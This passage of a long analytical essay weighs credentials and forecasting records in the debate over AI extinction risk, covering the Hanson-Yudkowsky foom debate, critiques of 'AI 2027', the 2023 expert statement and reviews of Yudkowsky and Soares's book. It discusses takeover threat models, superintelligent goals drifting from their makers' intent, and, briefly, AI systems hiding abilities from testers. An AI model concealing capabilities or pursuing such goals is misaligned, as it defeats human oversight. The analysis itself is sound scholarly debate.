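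Shah replied that the probabilities can matter a great deal. Suppose a donor wants to prevent a pandemic that would end humanity. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone anyway, preventing the pandemic saves humanity's future in only one case out of 10,000. If the risk from AI is 50%, the same work saves that future in half of all cases, so it is 5,000 times as valuable. The 99.99% figure was second-hand, and others in the thread guessed that Yudkowsky's considered view was nearer 95%, but even then the difference would be tenfold. Ngo's method may suit a researcher looking for ideas, but a donor dividing a budget has to ask whether the number is right.

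### Who won the debate with Hanson

Garfinkel's example from 2008 comes from a long argument between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They first argued on the blog Overcoming Bias, then met for a live debate in June 2011. MIRI published the material as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local increase in an AI's ability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the two men, summarizes "fast" as meaning weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

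Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". In his scenario, a small team with some deep insights writes an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, and the AI soon surpasses the rest of the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating the computing power and accumulated knowledge that AI would need, and expected slower progress.

Yudkowsky argued that a human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, that the brain doesn't look very complicated compared with an operating system, and that a small change in brain design seems to separate people from chimpanzees. Garfinkel found this argument too weak to support such an extreme forecast. He wrote that the size of the genome might limit how much code a human-level AI needs, but computing power could still be the main obstacle to building one.

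On that point Hanson has done better. Companies built today's leading systems with vast amounts of data and computing power, and no small team has overtaken them. But Hanson made bad predictions too. He praised Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, and expected AIs that could use Cyc well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing instead. Branwen thought the success of simple, general designs across many fields fit Yudkowsky's picture much better than Hanson's. Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI, thought Hanson did better in expecting gradual progress spread across many groups, but did badly on dates. Yudkowsky says that he himself did better overall.

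Scorers disagree partly because neither debater attached probabilities to most of his claims, so each scorer has to choose which claims to count and how much weight to give them. Also, Yudkowsky's central claim was only that a sudden jump would come "at some point", so no amount of gradual progress before human-level AI arrives can refute it, though such progress can make the reasons he gave look weaker.

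### Credit for being early

Several commenters thought Garfinkel had left out Yudkowsky's greatest success, treating AI as a serious danger when almost nobody else did. Branwen argued that the researchers who now consider Yudkowsky's scenarios too extreme might not be working on the subject without him. On this view, anyone who counts their disagreement against him should also count how far the field has moved in his direction.

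Garfinkel answered with an analogy to someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates but stayed far below 50%. The person had noticed something important early, but 50% could still have been much too high. In the same way, Yudkowsky can deserve credit for raising the subject without his present estimate deserving extra weight. A commenter added that someone inclined to expect disaster will look harder for neglected dangers and may well find a real one.

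Another commenter cited a mailing-list exchange from December 1998 in which Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom, a philosopher, replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without having any motive to act morally. Bostrom saw this before Yudkowsky did, and it later became one of the foundations of both men's warnings.

Yudkowsky's old dates can look better or worse depending on the comparison. In 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic estimate for an AI that would improve itself past human level, which was too early. One of his defenders argued that most people at the time would have said such an AI was nowhere in sight, and that he might prove closer than they were. This is a fair defence of the AI forecast, but in the same sentence as that forecast, Yudkowsky also predicted a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015.

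### "AI 2027" and its critics

Kokotajlo has a more deliberate forecasting record. In August 2021, after leaving his philosophy doctorate unfinished and before joining OpenAI, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story. More than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he predicted models that reason step by step, American restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He also gave AI propaganda a larger role than it seems to have played so far. The story's correct predictions became his main qualification as a forecaster.

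In April 2025 he and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a much more detailed scenario. In it, AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and are superintelligent by the end of the year. One of its two endings is human extinction. He and his co-authors supported the scenario with statistical models, and they have stressed that its events happen faster than in their median forecast.

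Ali Farhadi, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told the *New York Times* that the forecast "doesn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence". He had the credentials that Kokotajlo lacks, but he criticised the forecast rather than Kokotajlo's education. His remark as quoted gave no supporting argument, so readers could accept or reject it only on his authority.

A pseudonymous blogger, titotal, who describes himself as a physicist, gave reasons that anyone with some mathematics could check. In June 2025 he published a long critique of the models behind the scenario's dates. One of them tracks the length of task that an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In one version, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the doubling before. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take

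T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The total stays below 10T however large n becomes, so the curve reaches infinity within a fixed time. Ten doublings take about 6.5T and thirty take about 9.6T. Twenty extra doublings multiply the starting gap by about a million, so an AI that started a million times further behind would reach the same level only about 3T later. If T is four and a half months, that delay is 14 months. If every doubling took four and a half months, it would be seven and a half years. Titotal objected that a forecast so insensitive to current AI capabilities mostly reflects the choice of curve, and that the authors had too little evidence for that choice.

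The argument for the acceleration was that a person who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year one, so later doublings might well be easier than earlier ones. That makes some acceleration plausible, but it doesn't establish that the right figure is 10%. Eli Lifland, who led the work on the models, accepted some of titotal's corrections and defended the general approach.

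Titotal was harsher about presentation. He objected to people promoting rough models and science fiction together as rigorous research, though he had no objection to either on its own. His complaint was about the authors' conduct and would have applied equally to professors. Neither his criticism nor Farhadi's depended on Kokotajlo's lack of a doctorate.

### The authors grade themselves

In early 2026 the authors compared their scenario with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. The authors judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, although such predictions are easier to grade generously. They later revised the 65% estimate to "more like 75%".

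At 65% of the predicted pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. If everything slowed down equally, the events it places at the end of 2027 would happen in the first half of 2029, or in late 2028 at 75% of the pace. This calculation is crude because the scenario speeds up once AI begins to do most AI research, so a small delay before that point may not stay small or grow in proportion.

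The AI Futures Project chose what to measure, how to combine the results and how to treat doubtful cases. One component was how much AI speeds up AI research. The project explained that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high because it was made before METR, an AI evaluation organisation, published a study finding that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By early 2026 the project thought the speed-up had only just reached the level it had originally assumed for early 2025. This component therefore scored very badly, mostly because the project had revised its estimate of the starting point.

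They deserve some credit for publishing a result that showed progress was slower than their scenario predicted. But they wrote the scenario in the spring of 2025, so the graded predictions covered only about nine months, and a forecaster would have done fairly well over that period by extrapolating existing trends. It is also unclear what result would have counted as failure, since they had never called the scenario their median forecast. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace could fit their expectations quite well.

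A better test puts the same questions to many people in advance. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran such a survey to collect forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track something like the "AI 2027 worldview". The AI Futures Project helped write that analysis too, but the respondents had submitted their forecasts before anyone knew the answers.

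### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger comparison, a tournament with 80 experts, some of whom specialized in AI, and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions. Most have no special knowledge of AI, so they are a good test of whether a forecasting record can replace a credential. Participants gave probabilities, exchanged arguments for several months and revised their answers. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

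By 2025 the institute could score the short-term questions. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress on standard tests, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts had given about a 21% chance that AI would do as well as it did on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the superforecasters about 9%. The experts had given an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July.

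Kokotajlo and his co-authors overestimated the pace of progress in 2025, whereas the experts and superforecasters had greatly underestimated progress. The questions and periods differed, so this doesn't prove that Kokotajlo is the better forecaster, but it does make it hard to dismiss him by pointing to people with stronger credentials or longer records. The superforecasters had proved themselves mostly on political and economic questions over a year or so, and their skill apparently didn't carry over well to such a fast-changing technology. Across all the subjects in the tournament, though, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

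### Why a good record says little about extinction

The institute also looked at whether people who were more accurate on short-term questions gave higher or lower estimates of existential risk, and found little relationship.

A result favours one forecaster over another only if they gave it different probabilities. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at 95% and another at 1%, but both give a 70% chance that an AI will pass some test by December. If it passes, both have done equally well, and the result doesn't help settle their disagreement about extinction. According to a comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky puts the probability of doom above 99% and Hanson puts it below 1%. Another comment suggests that they mean different things by "doom", since Hanson might welcome a future in which AIs replace people and settle the stars, which Yudkowsky might consider doom.

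Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against the weather on thousands of days. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no base rate for how often such systems destroy their makers.

Commenters under Garfinkel's post discussed this with a thought experiment. You and a friend, Eli, are tied up in a room with a strange device. Eli is 99% sure that it is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding each minute. If he were right, the chance of surviving ten minutes would be 1 in 1,024. After ten quiet minutes the probability that it is a bomb should therefore fall from 99% to about 9%:

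(0.99 × 1/1,024) / (0.99 × 1/1,024 + 0.01) ≈ 0.09

One commenter argued that survival can't count against predictions of doom, because nobody would be around to observe it if they came true. After considering the bomb, he mostly conceded the point, but he still found it odd to count a forecast against Eli when Eli could never have collected on a bet that it was right.

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast can count against him because he gave a date and it passed. He also warns that people will die if someone builds superintelligence, but no one has built it, so each year without disaster is almost no evidence about whether he is right. A more useful record would contain predictions about earlier steps on which the two sides disagree, such as whether AI systems will hide their abilities from the people testing them. Yudkowsky makes such a record hard to compile because he prefers not to turn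 his intuitions into probabilities and considers naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity".

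## Yudkowsky, LeCun and the scientists who joined the warning in 2023

Few readers have time to study a forecaster's record, so most rely on the short description printed with an article. On 29 March 2023, TIME magazine published Yudkowsky's (2023) article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. The magazine's two-sentence introduction called him a decision theorist who "leads research" at MIRI, and said he had worked since 2001 on aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, and was "widely regarded as a founder of the field".

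### How TIME described him

Each part of this description is defensible. Yudkowsky has published on decision theory, and Open Philanthropy had credited MIRI with explaining the problem early. But TIME didn't mention that he has no degree and has never trained a leading AI system. Calling him a founder of the field also raises Goldman's problem of the guru and his followers, since many who regard him as a founder came to the subject through his writing.

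That day, the technology news site Slashdot repeated the description almost word for word and presented it as its own in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down*. Anyone who saw both might have thought that two publications had judged his standing independently.

Yudkowsky wrote *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* in response to an open letter, published the same day, that asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He respected the people who signed the letter but didn't sign it himself because he thought it asked for too little. He thought that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a data centre that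 broke the ban, by airstrike if necessary, and that nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from such training runs. He later explained on Twitter that he had not meant that anyone should use nuclear weapons first.

The article therefore made claims in at least two fields. Decision theory has some bearing on what a superintelligent system would do with a badly chosen goal, but very little on how a nuclear power would respond to an airstrike. The case for accusing Yudkowsky of epistemic trespassing was stronger on nuclear strategy than on AI.

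### What LeCun objected to

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had already argued against the pause in a conversation with Andrew Ng, published as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. Both were sceptical of what they called "AI doomerism". In April LeCun and Yudkowsky argued with each other on Twitter. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is also very worried about AI, collected their posts in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (2023).

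LeCun wrote mostly about the argument, which he complained had no technical content. Until someone had a "semi credible design" for human-level AI, he wrote, people were "discussing the sex of angels". *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a wiki page that tracks Yudkowsky's predictions and debates, also attributes the phrase "vague hand-waving arguments" to LeCun but doesn't reproduce the post.

He also argued that the danger was manageable. He called a "hard takeoff", the sudden jump in ability that Yudkowsky calls foom, "utterly impossible". He thought that AI systems would try to dominate or destroy people only if someone designed them to, and that engineers would obviously design them not to. He cited governments' use of corporate law to control corporations as a model for controlling machines more capable than any individual. If engineers couldn't make such machines safe, he thought, the worst that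 could happen was that nobody would deploy them.

The complaint about vagueness was a fair criticism of the TIME article, which had no room for technical detail, but it also applies to LeCun. If nobody can say anything useful about a machine's safety before it has been designed, he couldn't know that a hard takeoff was impossible. His claim about deployment also assumes that engineers would notice the danger in time and that their employers would then hold back. One of Mowshowitz's readers thought the real disagreement was over how much warning people would get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop. Both questions are open, and a Turing Award is little help in answering the second.

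LeCun's remarks about Yudkowsky himself mostly concerned his conduct. He accused Yudkowsky of scaremongering that was already hurting people, including high-school students. In another discussion he used the word "Yuddite", a blend of Yudkowsky's name and "Luddite", but neither remark is about Yudkowsky's qualifications.

LeCun came closest to challenging credentials in a more general post. He wrote that an essential step in becoming a scientist is learning how to avoid "deluding yourself into believing false things", and that people learn this by doing a PhD and getting their papers through peer review. This passage doesn't mention Yudkowsky. One reader suspected LeCun was implying that Yudkowsky lacked this training, but was unsure of the context, so it would be unfair to report the post as an attack on Yudkowsky.

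LeCun's general claim about learning through scrutiny is partly right, and Yudkowsky has had less of that scrutiny than most scientists. Mowshowitz took LeCun to mean that this was the only way to learn, while some of Mowshowitz's readers thought LeCun meant it was one way among several. Either way, Hinton and Bengio had the same training as LeCun and disagree with him.

### Yudkowsky's answers

Yudkowsky didn't defend his credentials. When accused of frightening teenagers, he replied that if an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, depressing high-school students isn't a good reason to keep quiet about it. He was right if the danger was real, but that was what they disagreed about. LeCun could answer that someone who is probably wrong should consider the harm a false alarm does. Yudkowsky then said that LeCun was a senior employee of Facebook and had "contributed to a *lot* of cases of teenage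 depression", though he conceded in the same post that LeCun's conduct could never justify his own. This personal attack had no more bearing on AI than LeCun's remarks about scaremongering.

On corporations, he answered that people "scale very poorly", and he doubted that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant in every respect than John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to invent the modern computer. On this view, a corporation can do more things than one person but can't have an idea beyond its cleverest member, so corporate law has never had to control anything much more intelligent than the people who write it.

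One of Mowshowitz's readers tested this with the 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov won against a large crowd advised by strong players. Another reader replied that chess allows only one move at a time, while most work can be divided, so a company with ten times as many engineers can build far more cars. Each is right about some tasks, but LeCun's comparison depends on tasks like finding a loophole in a law, which is more like chess. Mowshowitz added that the law hasn't always controlled corporations, since the East India Company raised armies and came to rule a large part of the world's population.

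They also argued about a design that LeCun had proposed in 2022 in "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", a 60-page sketch of an AI loosely inspired by the brain. LeCun told Yudkowsky that this approach could guarantee "steerable and aligned" systems. Yudkowsky complains that critics haven't read him, but he replied that he had quickly skimmed the paper and seen nothing about alignment.

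Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, gave a better answer a few weeks later in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). Byrnes had read the paper closely and found that LeCun did claim in it that his design would lead to controllable and even kind AI. In that design, a fixed component called the Intrinsic Cost module works out how bad the machine's present state is, much as pain and hunger do for an animal, and the machine plans its actions to keep that cost low. The machine's behavior therefore depends on what the engineers put into the module. Byrnes argued that the design might lead to kind and controllable AI, but only if someone solved a hard technical problem with this module, which nobody had yet done. He corrected Yudkowsky on what the paper contained and answered LeCun on whether it was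 enough. He could do so because LeCun had supplied a design, as LeCun had asked the other side to do.

Mowshowitz was much less patient, calling LeCun's argument from corporate law "Obvious Nonsense" and saying he was acting in bad faith. Several readers quoted Upton Sinclair's line that a man can hardly understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Another replied that people should be more charitable to "a Turing Award winner, for God's sake". So the advocates' side also argued from who LeCun was, both against him and in his favor. A few readers focused on what he had said. One pointed out that Mowshowitz had attributed to LeCun a claim of zero risk that the linked post didn't contain, and Mowshowitz edited the line.

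### Hinton, Bengio and the statement of May 2023

That same month, in a Facebook discussion with the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, LeCun said he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton believed that AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the letter calling for a pause, and that Hinton had recently said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity.

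On 1 May newspapers reported that Hinton had left Google. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) write in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that he left mainly to be free to criticise the company. Hinton had denied this when the news appeared. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly.

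Hinton's reasons came from his own field. He had spent decades trying to build networks that learned as the brain does, assuming that making them more like the brain would improve them. Recent language models convinced him that digital systems might already have a better way of learning than the brain's. Thousands of copies of one model can each study something different and then share what they have learned by exchanging numbers, while people have to explain things in words. A reader can check this argument without knowing who made it, but only someone with long experience of neural networks could say with authority how surprising the new models were.

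On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it with many other AI researchers, including Russell. So did the heads of the leading AI companies: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

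Some of these people had spoken before. *Most leading AI experts believe that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous to humanity*, a collection of quotations on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a January 2023 interview in which Hassabis compared AI developers to experimentalists, many of whom "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". Like Alexander's 2015 list, a collection of quotations can't support a claim about most experts. But after the statement, no one could maintain that the people who worried about extinction didn't work in AI, as Brooks had said in 2017, or that experts saw no threat, as the headline on Etzioni's 2016 survey had claimed.

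A signature is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the statement gave no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would happen. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, but later explained in Schneier on Security's *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that the danger deserved serious attention, as pandemics and nuclear war do. Nobody endorsed Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom by signing, let alone his support for airstrikes.

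Hinton and Bengio count for more than the rest of the list under Goldman's test for whether agreement adds evidence. Both had good reason to think well of neural networks, since they had received a Turing Award for their work on them, and both changed their minds publicly late in their careers. They had probably heard versions of the advocates' arguments, so their agreement isn't fully independent, but they were much better placed than most readers to find a technical mistake in those arguments. Their agreement should make a reader more confident that the argument contains no simple error about machine learning. LeCun, who has the same training, continued to disagree, so the increase in confidence should be smaller than it would otherwise be.

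### What the critics said next

The objection that advocates lacked credentials should have lost most of its force in May. Critics mostly raised other objections, which suggests that credentials had not been their main concern. In July LeCun still considered fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", according to AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, described much of the talk of extinction as "more rhetoric than grounded analysis".

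The most influential criticism was an editorial in *Nature* on 27 June, in which the journal's editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. They argued that talk of extinction encouraged nations to race to develop AI and helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. They also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion, while others with relevant knowledge were left out.

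This last objection was a new kind of credential challenge. Brooks had complained that worried people didn't work in AI, whereas *Nature* complained that too many of them worked almost entirely in AI. Both complaints can be reasonable if the question is hybridized, in Ballantyne's sense. Sociologists or lawyers might well be better than AI researchers at predicting how governments, employers or armies will use AI. But *Nature*'s complaint is a weaker objection to the central worry, that people might lose control of a very capable system, because that risk depends much more on how such systems work.

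Critics also questioned the scientists' motives. At a conference in June, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI and once co-led Google's AI ethics research, described the warnings as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI. She asked why anyone should trust those who had praised the technology and were now warning about it. That is a good question to ask of Altman, whose company was raising billions of dollars, but it doesn't fit Hinton, who had just given up his job at Google, or Bengio, a professor in Montreal. Changing one's mind is a sign of bad faith only if the change is profitable. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) found mixed motives in every faction of the debate, with some people after business revenue and others concerned about national security, so Alexander's warning about ruling out every possible witness applies here too.

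Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch thought the main problem was distraction. Kaltheuner wanted attention to go to problems people already knew about, such as biased results, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues set out a formal version of the argument, in which talk of existential risk distracts from present harm by increasing hype and investment, letting executives dominate policy and leading politicians to concentrate on the future. They then looked for evidence of each step. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT explained this more simply and had also caused much of the worry about extinction. Extra money could in any case pay for work on both kinds of risk. They also noted that the signatories of the May statement included many academics, philanthropists and others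 who didn't share the executives' interests.

The paper isn't a neutral source, because one of its authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter calling for a pause. And a lack of evidence that warnings cause distraction isn't evidence that they don't. But Swoboda and colleagues also found hardly any scholarly publications that systematically developed the case against existential risk. Critics had mostly made it in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. This is awkward for those who had complained for years that Yudkowsky published on blogs, because by 2023 much of the best-known case against him had also appeared outside scholarly journals.

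### The Munk Debate

The two camps met in Toronto on 22 June at one of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio defended it with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. LeCun opposed it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. Each side had a Turing Award winner, so neither could win by attacking the other's qualifications. Tegmark was the only speaker who had made his name outside AI, though by then he had done machine learning research for several years.

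Mitchell combined two objections that critics had been making separately. She told El País in 2024 that she found it very unlikely that a superintelligent system wouldn't care about people's values, and that she thought the dramatic idea of extinction took attention away from more important things. The first objection is close to the argument Brooks made in 2017 and is open to the same reply. The second doesn't depend on the first, because someone who thought extinction quite possible might still want more attention for present harms.

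About 67% of the audience agreed with the motion before the debate, and about 64% did afterwards. Munk Debates awards victory to the side that gains support, so LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won. The ticket buyers were not a representative sample of the public, and a change of three percentage points is small. The vote is not evidence about AI, but it suggests that few laypeople changed sides after hearing experts of equal standing disagree for an evening. Lewis would roughly advise people who started out uncertain to stay where they were. Most of these listeners had not started out uncertain, however, and Lewis would have wanted them to become so.

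### Price's reply to *Nature*

The philosopher Huw Price thought the editors of *Nature* had missed a basic principle, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Someone who wants to set a danger aside must therefore be much surer than someone who wants to look into it. Price set out the principle in a letter to the journal with Matthew Connolly, and at greater length in an essay, Price (2023), *Big Bang, Low Bar*.

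Price took this from ordinary practice. Emergency departments treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because sending home one person who is having one is far worse. Criminal courts do the reverse and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. In each case, who has to prove what depends on which mistake is worse.

Price's main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster rockets, had warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while engineers questioned by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about one in 100. Price admitted that the comparison with AI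 is imperfect, because the Thiokol engineers had designed the part they were worried about and no one has designed a superintelligence.

For AI, Price suggested commercial aviation as a very rough standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is about one in 10 million per flight. He thought a danger to the whole species should be at least that unlikely before anyone ignored it. He argued that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to be so sure, and that it was dismissing people like Russell, who was "a long way from the fringes". That phrase was partly a reply to the *Washington Post*, which a week after *Nature*'s editorial had traced the worry to "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". Price would apply the same test to critics with excellent credentials, so LeCun's expertise alone would not justify setting the danger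 aside. He would also have to show that he had allowed for the chance of being wrong.

Price considers an obvious objection, Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are large enough, anyone can demand anything by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster. He replies that this isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people have claimed are far from tiny. But those figures come from the people whose judgement is in dispute. If his reply depends on trusting their estimates, readers still have to decide who is a competent judge. That became easier after May 2023, since Hinton and Bengio were among the advocates.

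A bigger difficulty is that the principle sets a different bar for each response to a danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that enforcing Yudkowsky's ban carried a one in 1,000 chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people. The expected cost would be a million lives. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the ban would have to reduce the chance of extinction by at least

1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1/8,000

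to be worth that cost. This is over a thousand times higher than Price's bar of one in 10 million. Someone who put the risk of extinction at one in a million would have to take it seriously by his standard, and should still reject the ban. People who think that extinction would also destroy the value of countless future lives would set the bar much lower, and people who fear losing the benefits of AI would set it higher.

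Price defended only the milder conclusion that people should keep an eye on the danger and work on present and future risks together. He took no side on how likely the danger was. His case is enough to rebut an editorial that told people to stop talking about the subject, but not a critic who accepts that the risk deserves study and objects to its share of the attention. Much of *Nature*'s editorial can be read as making that objection, though its dismissal of "fearmongering narratives" can't. Price also had a personal interest as a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

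### Moved goalposts or several objections

Advocates tend to see 2023 as further proof that critics change their standards once those standards are met, as Alexander had complained in 2015. After some of the field's most eminent scientists joined the warning, critics called them naive about society or said they served industry. The *Washington Post* was still writing about "fringes" more than a month after Hinton and Bengio signed the statement.

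But these objections came mostly from different people, who hadn't changed their own demands. Gebru had worked on biased and harmful AI for years, and never suggested that Hinton's agreement would persuade her. LeCun's engineering objections were also old. In an undated statement that Muehlhauser reproduces on his website, LeCun compared a dangerous AI to a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off, and thought it would take many stupid mistakes to build one. The statement probably predates AlphaGo's 2016 win over a world champion, because LeCun wrote that computers could play Go "better than most humans". He made much the same case to Yudkowsky in 2023.

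Someone with three separate reasons for a conclusion can reasonably keep the conclusion after losing one of them, but can't reasonably keep using the lost reason or act as though it had never mattered. Most of the named critics meet this standard fairly well, since few of them still claimed after May 2023 that no real expert was worried.

LeCun's case is the hardest to interpret. In April he told Aaronson that Hinton and Bengio saw no significant chance of extinction, which suggests he gave their opinion some weight. By the end of May both had publicly said otherwise, but he remained as confident as before. He may have mentioned them only to reassure people, while his own reasons were always about engineering, but in that case their opinion shouldn't have reassured anyone in April either.

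## Reviews of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, and it appeared on the *New York Times* bestseller list of 5 October. Critics had spread their objections across interviews, editorials and social media in 2023, but many of them now responded to the same book at the same time. Neither author has a doctorate, so the reviews help show whether critics hold that against them and what else they object to.

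### The argument of the book

According to Mowshowitz's *Book Review*, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence under two conditions its title omits: anything like the present circumstances, and anything close to current techniques. Engineers train AI systems instead of writing their goals in by hand, and the book compares this training to evolution. Someone who knew only how natural selection works would hardly have predicted that people would like sucralose, or sex with contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence's goals would end up just as far from what its makers intended, and that keeping people alive would not be the best way to achieve most such goals. They expect it to win any conflict, and since nobody could learn from a fatal mistake, people would get only one attempt.

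Yudkowsky and Soares want governments everywhere to halt the development of more capable AI. Collier writes in *More Was Possible* that they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips. Mowshowitz agrees with the book's thesis except that he would put "probably" before "dies".

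### What reviewers said about the authors

The clearest case of a reviewer citing missing expertise as a reason for criticism is Ball's *The end is nigh* (2025) in the *Spectator*. Ball noted that Yudkowsky and Soares often admit they are "stepping outside their expertise" but still make "huge, confident recommendations". He was discussing their plan to enforce a ban by having nuclear powers track AI research closely and attack any country that continued it. Ball thought this could easily start a nuclear war, and he found it absurd to assume that China would accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research.

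Ball used the challenge fairly. He applied it to geopolitics, where neither author has special training, and he said what he thought they had got wrong. He didn't use it against their claim that superintelligence would be fatal. On that claim, he said they explain current models well and argue that a far more capable AI could easily kill everyone, but don't explain how anyone would get from current models to such an AI or why safeguards would have to fail.

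Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, published in the *New Statesman*, was far more hostile. He recounted that Yudkowsky burned out at about 11 and left mainstream education, made fun of Yudkowsky's fan fiction, and denied that he is "a serious person". He never said that the missing schooling was the reason for this judgment. His theory was that Yudkowsky is really writing about his fear of death, and he quoted from Yudkowsky's eulogy for his brother, who died at 19. But by Watkins's account, the same fear once made Yudkowsky eager for superintelligence, because it might let people live forever. Since that fear could lead someone to want to build superintelligence or to ban it, it doesn't help a reader decide which is right. Watkins ended by saying he couldn't tell readers whether AI would kill them.

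In the *Guardian*'s *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) looked at Yudkowsky's forecasts instead. He recalled Yudkowsky's failed prediction about nanotechnology but added that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right. He also cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median probability for an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%, or 9% among those who had thought about the question a lot. Yudkowsky's figure is above 99%, which Shariatmadari thought might reflect either monomania or unusually thorough engagement with the problem. The survey can't show which, because people who are already worried probably think about the subject more.

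Several writers compared the authors to religious figures. Kevin Roose, in a *New York Times* profile reprinted by DT Next as *DoomsdAI*, called Yudkowsky Silicon Valley's version of a "doomsday preacher", though Mowshowitz, in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, considered the profile fair and mostly accurate. Stephen Marche's review in the same newspaper, which covered three AI books (Simanaitis, *A.I. Primers*, 2025), was harsher. Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, reports that the *Times* likened the book to Scientology. Marche also complained that the book didn't define "superintelligence" or "intelligence", but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that it defines them on pages 4 and 20.

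Calling someone a preacher or a guru has much the same effect as pointing out that he has no degree, since it leads readers to think he isn't the sort of person who has evidence. The label is also harder to answer, because people can at least check whether someone lacks a degree and decide how much it matters.

Other descriptions erred in the authors' favour. Penguin, the book's British publisher, introduced them on its page for the book as "two pioneering researchers in the field", a generous but arguable description of their work on alignment. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* called Yudkowsky a "philosopher and computer scientist", though he has no degree in either subject.

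### Reviews that attacked the reasoning

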